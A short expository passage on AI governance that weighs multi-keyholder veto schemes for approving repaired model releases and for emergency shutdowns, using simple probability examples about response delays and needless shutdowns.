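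Spreading a veto among several holders makes it harder for any one of them to abuse, but it also slows decisions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that slowing chips remotely or revoking their licences should require several countries to agree, under rules that lapse unless those countries renew them. Suppose a developer finds that criminals are using its model to attack hospitals and needs three outside keyholders to approve a repaired version. If each has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, there is only a 73% chance that all three will. Requiring any two of the three raises this to 97%, but then no single keyholder can block a release.

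The developer could let any one keyholder switch the model off, so that a faulty model isn't left running. This makes an emergency stop fast, but it also lets each keyholder demand concessions by threatening a shutdown. If there were three keyholders, and each independently had a 2% chance a month of stopping the model by mistake or to win a concession, the chance of at least one needless shutdown in a year would be about 52%. A hospital that relied on the model might reasonably prefer that a committee decide, even if it took longer.
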